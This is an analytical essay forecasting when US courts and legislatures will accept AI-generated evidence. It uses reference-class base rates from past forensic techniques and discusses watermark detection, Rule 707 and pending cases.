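Independent tests could help AI tools more than any legal change, as they did with laser speed guns. They can also expose a tool's limits before it reaches court. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarking methods against the Daubert factors and a federal guide to digital forensics. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into AI-written text so that software can recognise it later. A prosecutor might offer a detected watermark as proof that a machine wrote a document. Paraphrasing the text removed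 every detected watermark for two methods and 98.3% of them for the third.

A missing watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote a text, because anyone can remove a watermark by rewording the text. The paraphrasing result doesn't show how often software finds a watermark in human writing, an error that would matter more to a defendant. A court would need both error rates, measured on texts like the one in the case.

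*Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools can fall short of the Daubert test without thorough independent validation, partly because courts often know little about the private data used to test them. This is a reasonable description of what the test requires, but it is too strong as a prediction, because courts have admitted many techniques without such validation. The forecasts here allow for courts admitting poorly tested tools.

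### An expert with a machine-learning analysis

The closest precedent is DNA mixture software, but it has no firm date of first use, so we can't calculate a rate from it. The next best reference class is the eight techniques with firm dates of first use. Two of them, DNA profiling and risk scores in commitment trials, won appellate approval within four years. With the small-sample correction, the rate is (2 + 0.5) ÷ (8 + 1), or 28%, before three adjustments.

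- **Level of court.** Both of those first approvals came from intermediate state courts, which wouldn't count here. This lowers the rate to about 20%.
- **Number of tools.** The rate is for one technique, but experts use many kinds of machine learning. If five tools each had a separate 20% chance, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Experts use more than five, but a judge who distrusts one will probably distrust others, so five is a rough compromise.
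- **Deference.** Appeals courts defer to trial judges on these rulings, so one favourable judge may be enough. This raises the forecast to 75%.

Trial judges have already ruled both ways. Morvillo Abramowitz contrasts *Sterlingov*, where the judge admitted the analysis, with *Celsius*, where the judge excluded it. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) warns that without a uniform standard, courts will improvise and reach inconsistent results. Inconsistent results are bad for litigants, but they make this event more likely because it requires only one approval.

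The forecast would change most if a high court excluded a well-tested system only because nobody could explain how it worked. Other courts might follow the ruling, and the forecast should then fall to about 50%.

### The same analysis without an expert

Courts accepted none of the eight techniques without an expert within four years of first use. Radar was the quickest at eight years, and photographs took about 25. The corrected rate is 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 6%. With five tools, as before, the chance that courts accept at least one without an expert within four years is 25%.

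Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. He would treat AI statements as hearsay, because the rule against hearsay generally keeps a witness from repeating what someone else said. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

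But parties may not be using this gap in the rules. One witness told the committee that a search of cases up to January 2026 found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). Federal defenders say they are seeing AI evidence come in without one, but a party with an important AI result has good reason to hire an expert, and judges can demand one. Together, these points lower the forecast from 25% to 20%.

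The most informative event would be a conviction that depended on an officer's account of an AI tool's analysis of a phone's contents. If such a case reached a federal appeals court after a proper objection, the forecast should rise to about 40%.

### An expert who relies on a chatbot

Chatbots belong with the six techniques that scientists disputed from the start: breath testing, commitment scores, facial recognition, voice spectrograms, the polygraph and brain scans. ChatGPT is about four years old, so the forecast uses only the techniques that courts had not approved after four years. There were five, and courts approved one of them, voice spectrograms, by the eighth year. The corrected rate, which adds half an approval and one technique to those counts, is 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25%. The count of years for voice spectrograms starts at publication because nobody knows when police first used them.

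The number of attempts to introduce AI-generated analyses justifies a large increase in the forecast, to about 50%. Experts in every field can use a chatbot, whereas only a few specialists ran polygraphs or brain scanners. More experts will probably have to disclose that they used AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British judge told expert witnesses in November 2026 to be open about their use of AI. If American judges do the same, there will be more objections and therefore more rulings to appeal.

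The forecast then drops to 40% because many civil cases settle before any appeal, and because judges are likely to exclude experts who cannot explain a tool's analysis or sources. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes this risk as blind reliance. Judges may also exclude only part of an opinion. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a court that struck one faulty paragraph and found that the mistake damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. A partial ruling would count only if the surviving part depended on the chatbot.

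A copyright dispute in San Francisco could change this forecast more than anything else pending. Authors say an AI model memorised their works, and their expert used a language model to test for this. The defendants argued in July that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs doesn't make someone an expert (Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants*, 2026). In what appears to be the same case, the authors replied in August that their witness is an expert in language models and easily passes the test for admission (Mealey's *Authors*, 2026). If the court rules for the authors in detail, other experts will have a method to copy, and the forecast should rise to about 55%.

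### A federal rule on AI evidence

Past techniques don't help here, so the reference class is other proposals to change the federal evidence rules. Two changes to Rule 702 succeeded, and a change to Rule 801 reached Congress in April 2026 and was due to take effect on 1 December. Three other proposals failed or stalled: the first draft of Rule 707, safeguards for judges who let jurors question witnesses, and the complete removal of Rule 609, which lets lawyers use past convictions to attack a witness's credibility. This list excludes the narrower limit on using past convictions, which the committee approved in May 2026 but which is still unsettled. Counting the Rule 801 change as a success, the success rate is three out of six, or 50%, though the list is short and was chosen for convenience.

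To take effect by December 2030, any AI rule must also go out for public comment by summer 2028. The chance that one will go out by then is about 25%. The committee has working drafts, but the Justice Department opposes Rule 707 and officials may shelve the project. Multiplying the two figures gives about 12%. Congress could also pass a rule, but as of May no pending bill would have directly changed the evidence rules.

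The committee also has an easier option than adopting a rule. After the proposal on jurors' questions failed, it sent the safeguards to the Federal Judicial Center, which added them to its handbook for trial judges. It could send the Center the notes to Rule 707 in the same way. If the committee instead publishes a new draft by summer 2028, the forecast should return to its starting rate of 50%.

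### A state statute

Of the fourteen techniques with recorded milestones, only DNA profiling clearly had a state statute admitting its results within four years of first use. Indiana also passed a law on breath tests quickly, but it covered how jurors should interpret a result and did not approve the device. One in fourteen gives a corrected rate of 10%, or 17% if Indiana is counted as a second case.

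Several kinds of device could qualify. Cameras that detect drivers holding phones are a likely candidate because, like breath testers, they produce large numbers of minor cases. If three devices each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would qualify is 27%. Legislatures have mostly followed courts, and Bellin reports that states have not agreed on how to handle AI evidence, so 25% seems reasonable. The range is wide because a single legislature could settle the question in one session. A bill that passed one chamber with police support would raise the forecast most, to perhaps 50%.

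### Comparison with published predictions

The predictions below from lawyers and judges about AI evidence give no probabilities, so they can only show whether the forecasts point in the right direction. Bloomberg Law estimates that Rule 707 will take more than three years, and the 12% forecast also accounts for the considerable chance that no rule is ever adopted. Bellin expects AI-generated evidence to appear in court increasingly often and thinks that existing rules can handle it when an expert testifies. Both views fit a high forecast for the first event.

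In late 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the rules committee, said there might be no witness able to explain how a machine learns. He added that this "doesn't mean it's not reliable", only that the traditional Daubert analysis would not fit (Law360). If many judges agree with him, 75% is too high a probability for the first event, unless they accept test results in place of an explanation.

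According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Andrea Roth predicted that courts would agree, after a period of transition, on which AI technologies deserve judicial notice. Judicial notice would let courts admit the output of those technologies without an expert. But radar took eight years to reach that point, so even if Roth is right, the second event may not happen by 2030.

### Mistaking the first admission for adoption

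A forecast can easily go wrong if it counts one trial judge's decision as adoption. By that standard, the ruling in *Sterlingov* means that courts have already adopted AI analysis, and the probability is 100%. The first event in the table requires a high court's approval, which lowers the probability to 75%.

Routine admission is much less likely. Of the ten earlier techniques with usable dates for both their first admission and what followed, only one, risk scores in commitment trials, became routine within about four years. The corrected rate is 1.5 ÷ 11, or 14%. Five others became routine later, and four still have not, including voice spectrograms, which an appeals court approved in the same year as their first known admission. The median wait among the six that became routine was about 15 years.
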